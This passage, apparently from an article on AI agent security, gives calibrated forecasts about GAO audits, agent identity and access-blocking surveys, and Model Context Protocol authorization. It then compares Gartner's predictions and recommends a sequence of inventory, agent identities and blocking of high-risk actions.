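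2. **If GAO audits how at least ten agencies list AI agents or control their access, fewer than half will fully meet the requirements it checks: 90%.** In GAO's 2026 audits, only five of 22 agencies had complete zero trust plans and seven of 22 had complete, current device inventories. FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says* (2026) reports that none of 24 agencies had fully addressed selected practices for encryption that can withstand quantum computers. GAO may choose subjects where it expects trouble, which makes another poor result likelier. The chance that it publishes such an audit in time is perhaps 45%. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) already discusses agents as tools for attackers, but auditors need firm requirements to check against, and most guidance on securing agents is voluntary.

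3. **At least 60% of respondents to a Cloud Security Alliance survey will say that they give agents dedicated identities: 65%.** The share was 36% in the 2026 survey that Aembit sponsored. This forecast expects much faster progress than zero trust made, because suppliers can issue an identity whenever somebody creates an agent. Respondents could also choose several answers, so an organization that gave only some of its agents identities would count. Many of the same respondents will probably still use shared accounts for other agents. A repeat of the question would settle this one too.

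4. **Fewer than 35% of respondents will say that they automatically block actions outside an agent's scope: 70%.** Only 11% said so in the survey that Token Security sponsored, and a repeat could settle the forecast. The best reason to doubt it is that suppliers can turn blocking on for everybody. Anthropic made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users within a week of announcing the change in August 2026. But a supplier's default can stop an agent from deleting a database more easily than it can recognize an improper refund.

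5. **The Model Context Protocol will require authorization for every server reached over the internet: 30%.** A requirement would fix a common weakness and would be easy to write. However, some public services have no reason to demand a login, so the project will more likely keep authorization optional or require it only for certain tools. The published specification will settle the question.

6. **At least ten of GAO's 40 recommendations from its November 2026 zero trust audit will still be open: 80%.** This tests whether agencies are completing the groundwork that agents need. Most of the 17 agencies agreed with the recommendations, and a plan is easier to finish than a working control. But some of these gaps have lasted since 2021, and GAO has to confirm what an agency did before it closes anything. GAO's *Information Security* page shows the status of each recommendation.

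If the third and fourth forecasts both come true, organizations will be able to identify which agent took an action much more often than they can block a wrong action. If the fourth is wrong because suppliers have made blocking routine, the comparison with zero trust will have been too pessimistic.

### How other forecasts compare

Most published forecasts concern the number of agents or the harm they cause, and many come from Gartner. Perhaps the best known is that AI agent abuse will account for 25% of enterprise breaches by 2028. Intelligent CXO's *By 2028, a quarter of enterprise breaches will be traced back* (2024) reported that figure in December 2024. *Gartner预警：2028年四分之一安全漏洞源于智能体滥用* (张, 2026), a Chinese news report, gave the same figure in November 2026 and attributed the problem to poorly managed machine permissions. The estimate did not change in those two years, although the use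 of agents changed enormously. Gartner may have been right the first time, but no public body counts breaches in a way that could show whether it was.

In April, Gartner (2026) also predicted that 25% of companies' generative AI applications would have at least five minor security incidents a year by 2028, up from 9% in 2025. That seems plausible, though organizations that improve their monitoring will also find more incidents. Gartner's August forecast is that by 2029, more than half of successful attacks on agents will exploit weak access controls and prompt injection. This is very likely to be right, since those two categories cover most of the known ways to misuse an agent.

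The most optimistic prediction is about "guardian agents", AI systems that supervise other agents. Gartner expects them to let more than 70% of companies drop about half of their existing systems for protecting agents' activity by 2029, according to IT Brew's *Guardian agents are here and ready to disrupt the market* (2026). Organizations rarely retire old security tools that quickly. Google, for example, was still running its VPN years after it began replacing it. IT Brew also notes that guardian agents need supervision of their own.

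Gartner sells advice about these problems, so it gains when companies consider them urgent, as do security suppliers. *5 Bold Predictions for AI Agent Security in 2027* (Jungco, 2026) collects predictions from cybersecurity experts that range from rogue agents to gaps in cyber insurance. The insurance gaps could matter a lot, because if insurers refused to cover losses from agents without access limits, they would put pressure on companies that hadn't set them, much as the card networks did with chip terminals.

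### What to do first

Experience with zero trust suggests starting with an inventory, then fixing credentials, then controlling the most dangerous actions, and writing finer rules last. The NSA's guidelines for the Pentagon also begin with discovery, and Vazdar puts identity second. Gartner recommends setting policies before the inventory, but it also places the inventory before identity and permissions.

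The company with 200 agents should make an inventory that records each agent's owner, its purpose and what it can reach. It can combine platform registers with network logs and cloud bills, and ask employees what they use without punishing them for the answer. It can begin the next step once the list covers the agents with access to money, personal data or security settings, and shouldn't wait for a perfect list, which took Google years.

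Each agent then gets its own identity and access tokens that expire, so the security team can shut down one agent without locking out an employee. Systems can also start to block agents that have no registered identity, which improves the inventory of agents.

The company next picks a short list of actions that could do serious or permanent damage, such as paying a new account, deleting records, exporting data in bulk or changing permissions. It blocks most of them and sends the few legitimate ones to someone with time to read them. The company does this before writing finer rules because it limits the worst losses without requiring anyone to describe an agent's whole job.

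Finer rules, which set limits on single records and tasks, take the most work, and many depend on suppliers. By this stage the company can base them on logs of what its agents normally do. It can also copy Google's method and spend 30 days only recording what a new rule would have blocked before enforcing it. That should reveal many of the legitimate tasks the rule would break and reduce requests for exceptions.

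A known danger justifies acting before the inventory is finished. If the company discovers on the first day that an agent can pay strangers, it should block those payments immediately.
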